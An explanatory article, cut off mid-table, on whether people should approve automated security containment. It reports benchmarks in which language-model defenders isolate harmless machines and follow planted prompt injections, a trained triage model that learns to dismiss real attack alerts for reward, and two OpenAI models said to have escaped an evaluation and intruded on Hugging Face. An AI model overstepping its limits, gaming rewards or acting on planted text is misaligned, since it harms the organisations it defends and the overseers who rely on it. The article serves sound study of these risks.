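# Human approval in automated security incident response under time pressure

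## What containment is and where a person can approve it

Incident response is the work of detecting an attack on an organisation's computers, stopping it and repairing the damage. It became an organised trade in 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet, prompted the founding of the first Computer Emergency Response Team. In larger organisations the work now usually falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The term is used loosely. *SoK*, a research review by Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), cites a 2020 study that set out to provide the uniform definition the field still lacked. SOCs range from a room staffed around the clock to a few people who take turns being on call.

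Within seconds of flagging an attack, security software can now take a laptop off the network or lock an employee out of every system on its own. It is difficult to decide whether a person should have to approve these actions first, because waiting for a review can prevent mistakes but also gives an intruder more time to continue the attack.

### One incident, from alert to release

In an invented but ordinary case, a bookkeeper visits a website at 10:02 that shows her a fake prompt to update her browser. She runs the download, which starts a small script that contacts a server abroad. Monitoring software on her laptop matches this to a known pattern and at 10:03 sends the SOC an alert, an automatic notice of activity that may be part of an attack. Many alerts have harmless causes, so an analyst begins triage, the work of deciding what the alert means and whether it needs a response. The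 analyst finds that no other machine in the company has ever contacted that server, and learns from the IT department that it did not send out a browser update that morning.

The SOC has a playbook, a written or programmed sequence of response steps for one kind of incident, that covers malicious downloads. The analyst follows it and isolates the laptop at 10:14. This is containment, an action that stops an attack spreading. The laptop stays on but can exchange traffic only with the security team's console, so the analyst can keep examining it while the bookkeeper cannot use it to reach her mail or the accounts system. The script had copied the logins saved in her browser, so the analyst ends all her open sessions and has her choose a new password.

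After these steps, the malicious script is still on the laptop. The IT department removes it in the afternoon by wiping the laptop and reinstalling the operating system. The analyst checks that the laptop no longer tries to contact the server and releases it from isolation at 16:30.

Human judgement took up all eleven minutes between the alert and the isolation. Software could have isolated the laptop at 10:03. But if a clumsy but legitimate update from the IT department had triggered the alert, the same software might have needlessly cut off several hundred staff. Waiting for a person's judgement gives some protection against wrongful containment, which isolates a harmless device, but it risks late containment, which comes after damage that earlier action would have prevented.

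### What each action interrupts

In *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026), Tim Burke, who runs the consulting firm Quest Technology Management, lists the standard first-hour steps as isolating affected systems, restricting compromised accounts, blocking suspicious connections and stopping further movement. In practice, these steps are carried out through five common actions, each of which leaves the attacker with some capability.

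| Action | What it interrupts | What it leaves running | Who else feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Remote control of the device, and attempts to reach other machines from it | Malicious software already on the device, such as a program encrypting its files; use of passwords stolen from it | The device's user, or everyone who depends on it if it is a server |
| Suspend an account | New sign-ins under that name | On many systems, sessions opened earlier, until they expire | The account's owner, and any automated job that uses the account |
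| Revoke sessions | Access through sessions already open, including stolen ones | A fresh sign-in by an attacker who also has the password | The owner, who has to sign in again |
| Block an address | Traffic between the organisation and one internet address or domain | The same attack from a different address | Anyone who uses a legitimate service at that address |
| Cut off a network segment | Movement between one group of machines and the rest | Whatever the attacker is doing inside the segment | Users of every service that crosses the boundary |

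Analysts therefore combine these actions. Isolating the bookkeeper's laptop would not have ended a stolen session that the attacker was already using from elsewhere, and revoking the session would have left the script running. The actions also differ in how much they disrupt work. Signing in again takes the bookkeeper a minute, whereas cutting off a network segment can halt a warehouse or a hospital ward.

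### Four places for the person

In the most familiar arrangement, a person decides before the system acts. The system reaches an approval gate, where it must wait for the approver (whoever is entitled to approve or reject the action) to decide. If nobody answers, the laptop stays connected and the attack continues.

A veto window lets isolation go ahead if nobody responds, instead of blocking it until someone approves. The system announces that it will isolate the laptop in, say, five minutes, and a person can stop it within that time. The attacker can still act during those five minutes.

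With review afterwards, the system isolates the laptop at 10:03, leaving the attacker almost no time, and the analyst decides at 10:14 whether to keep it isolated. The harm from a mistake then depends on override latency, the time a qualified person needs to notice the action, understand it and reverse it. Losing a laptop for eleven minutes is a nuisance to a bookkeeper, but isolating a payment server for that long could do much more harm.

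A person can also set limits in advance on what the software may do. The head of security might allow it to isolate any staff laptop that raises this kind of alert, up to ten an hour, but never a server. Isolating a laptop within those limits is then a pre-authorised action. The head of security has made a judgement about this class of cases without seeing the individual case.

An organisation can combine these arrangements. It might pre-authorise the isolation of laptops, review each isolation afterwards, and keep an approval gate for any action that touches a server. The approval gate is the most vulnerable to a fast attacker, because the approver has to notice the request, understand it and answer before the intruder reaches the next machine.

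### How fast attackers move

The best-known measure of that speed is breakout time, the time an intruder needs to get from the first compromised machine to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. Its *Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

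Breakout matters to containment because the SOC has only one machine to isolate until it happens. In the invented incident, an intruder moving at the average speed would have reached a second machine at 10:31, well after the analyst acted. The fastest intruder would have reached one before the alert arrived. The average doesn't show how many intrusions fall near the average or the fastest time, and it excludes espionage.

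CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and remediating it within sixty. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's adversary tracking, told Columbus that "1-10-60 is kind of dead." Sixty minutes was well below the 2018 average but is more than double the newer figure of 29 minutes.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware (software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment). The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response consultancy. The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's malware or network tunnel during the initial infection.

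The 22-second median measures how quickly access changes hands, not how quickly the new holder does damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which about 70 minutes passed between an infection by a fake-update program and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. An approver who answered within half an hour could have prevented all of this, provided that someone had noticed the infection. The median also applies only to the 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations that involved hand-offs, up from 4% in 2022.

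Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers in its fastest cases took 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, while CrowdStrike recorded an intrusion in which the theft began within four minutes. Both companies sell defence against the attacks they time, and their customers are not a random sample. Chapman cautions in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* that the trends in such reports may not match what any particular organisation experiences.

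But Mandiant also reports that median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, and those that learned from an outsider took 25. Cutting ten minutes from an approval does nothing for a victim who notices after two weeks, but it is worth doing where detection is already fast, as it was on the bookkeeper's laptop.

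CrowdStrike's August *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The report now counts automated attacks as well as those with a person at the keyboard (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink*, 2026), so its totals are not comparable with those in earlier editions. At a sales conference in September, the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, declared breakout time "over" and described the 27-second record as "human speed with better tools", but by November his colleagues had not agreed on a measure to replace it.

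### Intrusions run by AI agents in 2026

The background to that announcement is a run of attacks conducted mostly by AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own next steps. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that Meyers counted 26 such attacks in 30 days. In a campaign against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, one agent picked tasks and another executed them. When a victim's defences blocked one attempt, the agent switched tactics 29 seconds later, and 17 minutes after that it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack) from the server that controls the network's logins. Meyers estimates that such agents run about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person.

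CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* describes an attack in late June in which an agent read an error message, rewrote its code and tried again within 31 seconds, although a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers. In July, Amazon watched an agent complete an entire attack in 12 minutes 42 seconds, but the target was a honeypot, a decoy built to attract attackers, and no SOC was trying to stop it.

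An attack can last for days even when each step is fast. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes how agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves over roughly four days in early July and broke into 85 employee accounts. Its title overstates the agents' autonomy, since Taiwan's digital ministry described a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. The same month, agents spent a weekend inside Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were two OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal evaluation, according to Cyber Daily's *AI agents caught after break-and-enter spree!* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-based triage with raising the alarm. The company's fixes included changing its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within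 minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend coverage had been weak.

The clearest timings come from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that agents attacked in September. The agents gained full control of its helpdesk server in seconds. DIVD detected them in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine to contain the attack. Columbus dates the attack to 21 September and Muncaster says DIVD noticed it on the 24th, so the 19-minute figure is somewhat uncertain. Existing divisions in the network kept the intruders from going deeper, but they had already taken volunteers' data. DIVD has no SOC and its team had to assemble in person, so its 28-hour response is a poor guide to how long a staffed centre would take. Still, nearly all the time passed after detection, and Burke advised settling in advance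 who has the authority to contain an attack.

### Why a fast attack and a slow one need different arrangements

When an intruder breaks out in 27 seconds, even a diligent person cannot approve containment in time. People can then only influence the response by setting limits in advance or reviewing it afterwards. Approval can work when breakout takes 29 minutes, if the request reaches someone who is awake and can understand it quickly.

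In espionage cases, by contrast, Mandiant's median dwell time was 122 days. Kutscher describes a malicious program called BRICKSTORM that hides on routers and similar equipment, survives reboots and standard clean-up, and has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. An intruder of this kind has probably prepared several ways back in. Isolating the first suspicious machine warns the intruder and leaves the other routes open, so the SOC often does better to find them all and close them together. Containment also disrupts more people, since cutting off a gateway for remote staff disconnects everyone who uses it. After four months, an hour spent obtaining approval makes little difference, and the approver has a substantial decision to make.

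At the first alert, however, the SOC may not know which kind of intrusion it has. Kutscher advises treating even routine malware alerts as signs that a second group is about to arrive. According to Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent*, the signals that catch human intruders also catch AI ones, but the AI ones move faster. AI agents can also combine the two problems, so that containment takes the coordination of a response to espionage with far less time to arrange it. Unit 42 investigated an attacker whose agents quickly set up overlapping footholds in login keys, cloud accounts and the systems that build and release software, and it recommends containing them all at the same time.

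Someone still needs to be on call for a slow attack. SANS, a security training organisation, includes in its readiness questions whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack along several paths began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. If nobody would be, requiring approval at that hour means leaving the attacker alone until somebody wakes up.

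## What goes wrong when machines contain alone and when people act late

An organisation with nobody awake at 2 a.m. on a Saturday could let software contain attacks without asking anyone. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this with four language models, which are AI systems that work by reading and writing text. Each model defended a simulated company against an intruder and had the authority to act on the company's machines and accounts.

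In each run, called an episode, the intruder sends a deceptive email, uses the login it captures, moves to a second machine, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. The defending model has 15 steps, and in each one it can search the logs, open an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset a user's account or file its report. Every episode includes a real attack, so some containment is always justified. Barnes counts a containment as wrongful if its target had no part in the attack. Each model played 40 episodes.

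| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Containments preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but it usually contained something harmless as well. All four made roughly three wrongful containments for every seven correct ones. With 40 episodes per model, the rates of wrongful containment could be off by 12 to 15 percentage points, so the order of the middle two models is uncertain, but the difference between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be explained by that error.

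Sonnet's lower rate of wrongful containment, which Barnes reads as a sign of partial restraint, comes mainly from its acting in fewer episodes. It acted in 25 of its 40 episodes and made a wrongful containment in 18 of those 25, or 72%. In the other 15, it left a real attack running. Among the episodes in which the other models acted, the rate was 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2.

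Barnes deliberately left a penalty for missed containment out of OpenSec's scoring, intending to add one after models had learned to pick the right targets. OpenSec therefore measures wrongful containment but provides almost no information about late containment. In Barnes's example episode, GPT-5.2 acted before the intruder reached a second machine, but its score barely reflects that benefit.

Barnes also didn't put human analysts through the same episodes. An analyst with 15 steps and misleading evidence might isolate the wrong machine too. The results are a good reason not to let these models act alone, but they can't show how much an approver would have helped.

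### Looking at evidence before acting

One safeguard is to require the software to check trustworthy evidence before it contains anything. OpenSec labels every log entry, email and alert as untrusted, corroborated or verified, and for each containment Barnes checks whether the model had first fetched trusted evidence about that target. A model that isolates a laptop after reading only an anonymous email about it fails the check, but it passes if it opens a verified log for the laptop first. Three of the four models failed on most of their containments, and the fourth, DeepSeek, passed on slightly more than half.

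The measure records what the model fetched, though, and a model can fetch evidence that clears a laptop and still isolate it. In a follow-up post, *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), Barnes extended the test to eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked evidence most often, before 72.2% of its containments, but it also made a wrongful containment in 92.5% of episodes. That was about twice the rate of its predecessor, which had checked far less. An approver who asked only whether the model had checked the evidence would have approved most of Sonnet 4.6's containments.

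Across the eight models, 45% to 97.5% of episodes included a wrongful containment. Barnes describes these in the post as episodes the models should have left alone. That doesn't match the paper's definition, under which every episode had an attack to contain and the wrongful ones were those where the model also contained something else.

The emails and logs in OpenSec include prompt injections, which are text that an attacker plants to steer a model that reads it. Blunt commands to ignore instructions rarely worked, but text that fitted the business context led the four original models to act on planted details in 15% to 25% of episodes. An attacker who succeeds this way could make the defence isolate a machine of the attacker's choosing.

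All of these models now have successors, and two later benchmarks cover more recent systems, but neither gives them live containment tools. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's own investigation agent on 794 cases derived from real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. If each verdict led straight to containment, about one in four false alarms would result in wrongful containment.

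*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk copies from ten compromised cloud servers. The models reliably found the problems that alerts had already exposed but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert, and no model found and repaired every problem on any server. This matters for ending containment as well as starting it, because a model that has dealt with everything in the alerts may still be wrong to release the machine.

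### The Microsoft account lockouts of April 2025

Automation also causes wrongful containment outside simulators, even when no language model is involved. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes finding on Saturday 19 April that Teams would no longer sign in. At 05:01 UTC, a Microsoft component the administrator had never come across had forced the account to sign in again. Entra ID, the service organisations use to manage sign-ins to Microsoft's cloud products, also listed the account as high-risk because of "leaked credentials" and blocked it.

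As far as Microsoft could tell, the credentials had not leaked. Its support staff told customers that on the Friday the company had found copies of some users' sign-in tokens in its internal logs. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which mistakenly generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Those users should only have had to sign in again, but the false alerts locked them out. Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to Sunday 20 April, while the administrator's logs date them to the day before, and the post does not resolve the discrepancy.

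An approval gate might not have helped. An approver reviewing this one account would have seen a warning from Microsoft that its credentials had leaked, and little to contradict it. The administrator suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway, reasoning that nobody should take chances with passwords. The stronger clue that the alarm was false was that many organisations had the same problem at once, which someone reviewing accounts one at a time could easily miss.

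The reset unblocked the account, so a user who knew what to do could override the block quickly. The administrator's organisation had only one affected account, while others reported several. The post gives no basis for estimating the total number of affected accounts, or how many real account thefts the same automation stops in an ordinary week.

### People and automation against the same attacks

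Neither OpenSec nor the Entra case includes a comparison with people. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) does, though the people are simulated. The setting is an artificial company with 200 staff, 343 devices and about 415,000 log events a day, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The events include attacks and harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage.

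Over a day and a half, 73 attacks began. Detection software combined weak signals into 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the attacks. The other 34 raised no alert, so no approval arrangement could have affected them.

A language model judged each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and stated its confidence between 0 and 1. Canale used these verdicts to simulate three response policies. In the first, a person reviews every alert. In the second, the system immediately isolates the affected user, device or service if the model judges the alert malicious with confidence of at least 0.8, closes the alert if the verdict is benign, and sends the rest to a person. The third raises the confidence threshold for isolation to 0.95, and Canale reports only the number of actions for it.

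| Policy | Attacks contained, of 73 | Median time to containment | Human reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Wrongful automatic actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | none | none |
| Automatic at 0.8 confidence | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 confidence | – | – | – | 14 | 1.3 |

Automation was about three times as fast and left people with a twelfth of the reviews, but it contained barely half as many attacks. The two median times also cover different sets of attacks, so if the 17 that automation contained were the more obvious ones, people might have been quicker on those too.

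The human median is borderline against an intruder moving at the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported, while the automatic median is comfortably faster. Neither would stop the fastest intruders. The model takes only seconds per alert, so most of the 8.9 minutes was probably spent waiting for enough signals to raise an alert, and removing the approver doesn't shorten that wait.

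Canale models the human reviewer as little more than a delay drawn from a distribution based on working hours. The comparison doesn't account for how accurately people approve, or whether they do the 76th review of the day as carefully as the first. The figure of 32 is therefore closer to what attentive reviewers could achieve than to what a tired team would.

The stricter policy cuts wrongful actions by a third, but it also cuts correct ones, from about 14 a day to 12.7. Over three days, it would spare about two harmless users or services and make about four correct isolations wait for a person.

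Its threshold also relies on the model's stated confidence, which poorly predicts whether its answer is right. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two commercial models in the study scored 0.25 and 0.18. Small models that Canale trained for the same job output a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, so a threshold could not separate their good answers from their bad ones.

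A real company would see a lower ratio of correct to wrongful actions than the simulation's 14 to two. Canale acknowledges that the simulation has about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real fleet would see. Fewer attacks would mean fewer correct actions, but the wrongful ones would continue because they come from harmless activity. With one attack a day and everything else unchanged, there would be about 0.3 correct actions a day and still two wrongful ones. This rough calculation suggests that most automatic isolations could be mistakes even with a model that performs as well as Canale's.

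### Why automation contained fewer attacks

The automatic policy fell behind human review mostly because it dismissed alerts. When the model judged an alert benign, the system closed it without anyone seeing it. In the main triage tests, Canale sent every alert to one of two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or the newer Gemini 4. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%) with no open alert. Canale doesn't name the model used in the response simulation, but the 15-attack gap between human review and automation there falls within that range.

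In Canale's simulation, an undramatic decision that required no human approval let most of the attacks through. Discussions of approval gates tend to focus on more dramatic actions, such as isolating a server.

Attackers can encourage such dismissals. Canale had a second model write text into fields that an intruder controls, such as a file name or the stated reason for using emergency access, and retry after seeing each verdict. Cover stories worked best, such as a debugging program whose file name mentioned a support ticket and an authorised repair. Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any planted text, and it closed 56% of the remaining 27 within eight tries using cover stories. Gemini 4 was harder to mislead. It closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text and 17% of the rest after one try, and the next three tries didn't lead it to close any more.

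Training can make the problem worse. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and closing a real attack lost 1. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns an average of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, and sending it for review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the training favours discarding alerts with a 39% chance of being real, a rule few security managers would knowingly accept.

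After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen before, up from 36%. Canale suggests the reward as a likely explanation but could not confirm it. Making the penalty for closing an attack alert five times as large helped in one training run but not in another. More training on labelled examples, without the rewards, reduced the share of these alerts closed to 13%.

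Limiting which alerts the model could dismiss was the remedy that worked best. In Canale's recommended system, severe or high-risk alerts go to an analyst regardless of the model's assessment, and the model may close others only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Over three simulated periods, this system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of the model. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, it dismissed 4 of 23. Canale did not repeat the containment comparison with this system, so its effect on that comparison's figures of 17 and 32 is unknown.

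Even this system depends on what its detectors find. It found 88% of attacks of the kinds used to tune its rules and 17% of other kinds. In a separate test, one version of the detection software found 62% of attacks while raising no more than ten false alarms a day, but only 32% when the company and its traffic were ten times as large. On real data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the detectors had only sign-in records, they found the activity of a team playing the attackers just once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day. Canale's figures are best read as a comparison between arrangements under good conditions.

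### The Irish health service, 2021

Two breaches show the opposite error, in which software detected the attack but people did not act in time. The first hit the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health care. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, reports that on 31 March 2021 antivirus software on an infected workstation detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use to control machines and steal passwords. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the commands without blocking them.

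The intruder had been on that workstation since 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. Investigators found no significant activity between the detection and 7 May, so an approver would have had five weeks to decide whether to isolate one computer. Nobody made that decision, because the alert never became an incident that someone had to resolve. The HSE had about 15 people in security roles and, in PwC's assessment, no monitoring team able to investigate and respond to alerts across its systems.

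From 7 May the intruder spread to HSE servers and seven hospitals, and warnings became more frequent. On 13 May, the HSE's antivirus supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The same day, HSE staff looked into a warning from a hospital that PwC calls Hospital A and concluded that the attack was coming from the hospital, when it was actually coming from the HSE.

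At about 01:00 on 14 May, the intruder set off ransomware across the HSE and six hospitals. Staff then acted comparatively quickly. They declared a critical incident at 04:41, decided to cut the national health network's connections on a call at 05:10, and then switched off every HSE system. This stopped the intruder, but by then containment affected the whole health service. That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. The antivirus software had raised its first alert 13 days into the attack, but the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the time before the HSE recognised the attack at 57 days and the time to restore service at 130.

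PwC's review also describes two organisations that come close to a comparison group. Hospital A brought in outside specialists on 12 May, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall rules, and it escaped the ransomware. The Department of Health, which runs separate systems, got a warning from its security supplier on 13 May and had new protective software on most of its machines before the attack. That software blocked the ransomware almost everywhere. Both organisations had about a day, which was enough time for people to make the decisions.

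Hospital C also had a warning when its antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on 10 May. It asked its security supplier whether to worry, and the supplier replied that the risk was low because the software had already dealt with the threat. PwC found that the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. Hospital C did not investigate and was among the six hospitals hit on 14 May. Its staff trusted automatic containment that had not worked, a danger of automation that neither OpenSec nor Canale measures.

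Monitor mode alone does not explain the disaster, because blocking two tools might only have delayed the intruder. By 31 March the intruder had already arranged to keep access to the workstation after a restart. The HSE also had no useful approval gate, since no request went to a named person with a deadline. The software left the decision to people, but nobody had the job of making it. A staffed gate might have done much better.

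### Target, 2013

The evidence on Target, the American retail chain, is weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) relies on press reports and outside analyses. Its central claim about automatic deletion, that Target's security team had turned the function off, comes from *Bloomberg Businessweek*. ATM Marketplace repeats the claim and attributes it to two people who audited the performance of Target's detection system, made by FireEye.

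On this account, intruders had already placed malware on Target's payment terminals to copy card details. On 30 November 2013 they began installing a second program to send the copies out of the network. FireEye's system raised an urgent alert at each installation, and Target's other antivirus product had flagged the same server about two days earlier. The intruders began moving the stolen data out of the network on 2 December. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The intruders took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

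The committee's staff concluded that Target could have blocked the second program either by letting the system delete it or by following up on the alerts. As in Ireland, people had time to respond. The first FireEye alert came about two days before any data left, so a reviewer could have taken a whole working day and still stopped the theft.

Target's choice to leave deletion to its staff was common. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on the site DataBreaches.net, quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers disabled automatic deletion. The function had a reputation for mistaking harmless data for malware, and a mistake could stop a company's email and web traffic. The experts gave no count, but their explanation that customers left the decision to their own staff because they feared wrongful containment is plausible.

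Those staff then had to pick out the real attack. The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought Target's analysts might have taken it for another false alarm if the system often raised them. At Neiman Marcus, a department-store chain breached around the same time, employees had dismissed almost 60,000 alarms that the intruders set off. Both breaches became public because they ended badly. Companies that avoided an email outage by disabling automatic deletion had no reason to announce it, so these cases can't show how often leaving the decision to people was the right choice.

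## Recording an incident as benign, suspicious, confirmed or unresolved

The HSE's first antivirus alert went unaddressed for five weeks because nobody was responsible for deciding what it was. At Hospital C, the risk was judged to be low, but nobody checked the evidence for that judgment. A SOC can make both failures less likely by giving every case a decision state, which records what the investigation has concluded so far and why. An approver can then see whether a request to isolate a server is based on proof or suspicion.

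Most incidents fit one of four states. An incident is benign when evidence shows that the activity was harmless, such as a maintenance record that names the program and the machine. It is suspicious when the evidence suggests an attack but someone can still check a harmless explanation. It is confirmed when the evidence establishes an attack on the asset. It is unresolved when responders run out of evidence or time before they can determine whether there was an attack.

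A case is suspicious if an analyst still has something to check, and unresolved if the analyst has checked everything available without reaching a conclusion. An unresolved case can look more or less alarming than a suspicious one. It needs either a new source of evidence or a person willing to decide without it.

The confirmed state applies to one asset at a time. Ransomware on a file server confirms an incident on that server, but not on the mail server next to it. In OpenSec, the models recognised the real attack but also contained machines that were not involved.

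This is a working scheme, and the common data formats do not define it. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format for security data that joined the Linux Foundation in 2024 (Bly, 2024, *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Joins the Linux Foundation*), has a verdict field for incidents. Tenzir's *Incident Finding*, a vendor's copy of the format, lists "suspicious", "benign" and "insufficient data" among the values, but defines a suspicious incident only as one that is suspicious. lmodel's *Enum* reproduces the values that STIX, a format for sharing threat information, offers for malware scan results: malicious, suspicious, benign and unknown. STIX also allows other values. An organisation that adopts these words still has to write its own evidence rules.

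### One alert in all four states

In a hypothetical case, an alert at 21:05 shows that something on a company's file server has changed the extensions of 3,000 files in two minutes. Ransomware often does this as it encrypts files, and so do some archiving programs. The monitoring software marks the case suspicious and lists the name of the program responsible and any record of scheduled work as missing.

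By 21:15 the analyst knows that an archiving tool renamed the files and has found a change record from the previous week that lists the job and the folders it would touch. A sample of the files opens normally. The analyst records the case as benign, but only for that tool, in those folders, until the job's scheduled end at 23:00.

At 22:10, files in the payroll folder start changing names. That folder is not on the job's list, so the software reopens the case as suspicious. The server stopped sending its program logs at 22:02, so the analyst cannot see what is renaming the files. The analyst is not authorized to open payroll files, and the administrator who is authorized is not answering the phone. At 22:25 no checks are left, and the case becomes unresolved.

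The administrator calls back at 22:40, logs in, and finds scrambled payroll files and a ransom note, so the case is now confirmed. The earlier benign entry was correct about the 3,000 files it covered, and because it was limited to those files, the software could reopen the case at 22:10 instead of treating the new activity as more archiving.

### Severity, confidence and action are separate records

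Severity describes how much harm an incident could do. The payroll case was already severe at 22:10, when it was only suspicious, while a confirmed infection on a spare test laptop may do little harm. OCSF has separate fields for verdict, severity, confidence, status and action, but its severity scale mixes harm with response. "Medium" means that action is required, and "high" means that it is required immediately. A playbook that isolates machines at high severity could therefore isolate one when the verdict is "insufficient data".

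Confidence is harder to keep separate because the word has several meanings. In OCSF, it rates the accuracy of the rule that raised the alert. A language model's confidence is its rating of its own answer, and Canale found that this rating poorly predicted whether the answer was right. An approver can't tell from either number which evidence exists.

The action taken in response to an incident is not evidence of whether the incident was harmful either. If analysts treat a machine as compromised because the software isolated it, they use one wrongful containment to justify the next. The reverse mistake is to treat a case as harmless because the software blocked something, as happened at Hospital C.

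### What a yes-or-no verdict loses

Many triage systems can only dismiss an alert or escalate it to an analyst. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied how language models perform when limited to those two outcomes. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working log-search system. They selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, investigated every alert in five ways. In one, it made a few searches and answered in a single pass. In another, it searched step by step, and in a third, it took a majority vote of three investigations. In the other two, it reviewed its own answer before finishing.

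The single-pass method did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst method dismissed 70.2%. The model was much more likely to miss an attack when its searches returned nothing. The step-by-step method dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search found records and 98.6% when none did.

At least one of the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attacks using the same logs and search tools, so the evidence was usually available. Alerts that left few traces may still have been harder.

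An empty search was almost no evidence that an alert was benign. Across the five methods, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. Dismissing alerts at random would have produced about the same rate, since attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample.

When the two self-reviewing methods reread the same evidence, one tended to resolve doubt by escalating and the other by dismissing. The first changed 95 verdicts, mostly from dismiss to escalate, though it had found no new record in 74 of those cases. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. The second changed 157 verdicts, 79 of them from escalate to dismiss, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Together they corrected 41 mistakes and introduced 211. Tsegai and colleagues did not give the model a third option, so their results can't show how many of these errors one would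 have prevented.

### Letting the software answer "uncertain"

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses searches from a short menu, a second call to the model summarises the results, and a third gives one of four outcomes. "Malicious" and "benign" each require enough evidence. "Requires further investigation" sends the case through the process again, and "uncertain" is for cases with no clear conclusion and no promising clue to follow. The last two correspond roughly to suspicious and unresolved, although a case can go through again without any evidence pointing towards an attack.

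In a test, four small models each investigated two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server, 100 times per stretch. The first stretch contained an attack with hundreds of failed logins, and the second was quiet. In both, the starting alert read only "Suspicious behaviour".

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: benign | Attack: uncertain | Quiet: malicious | Quiet: benign | Quiet: uncertain |
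|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
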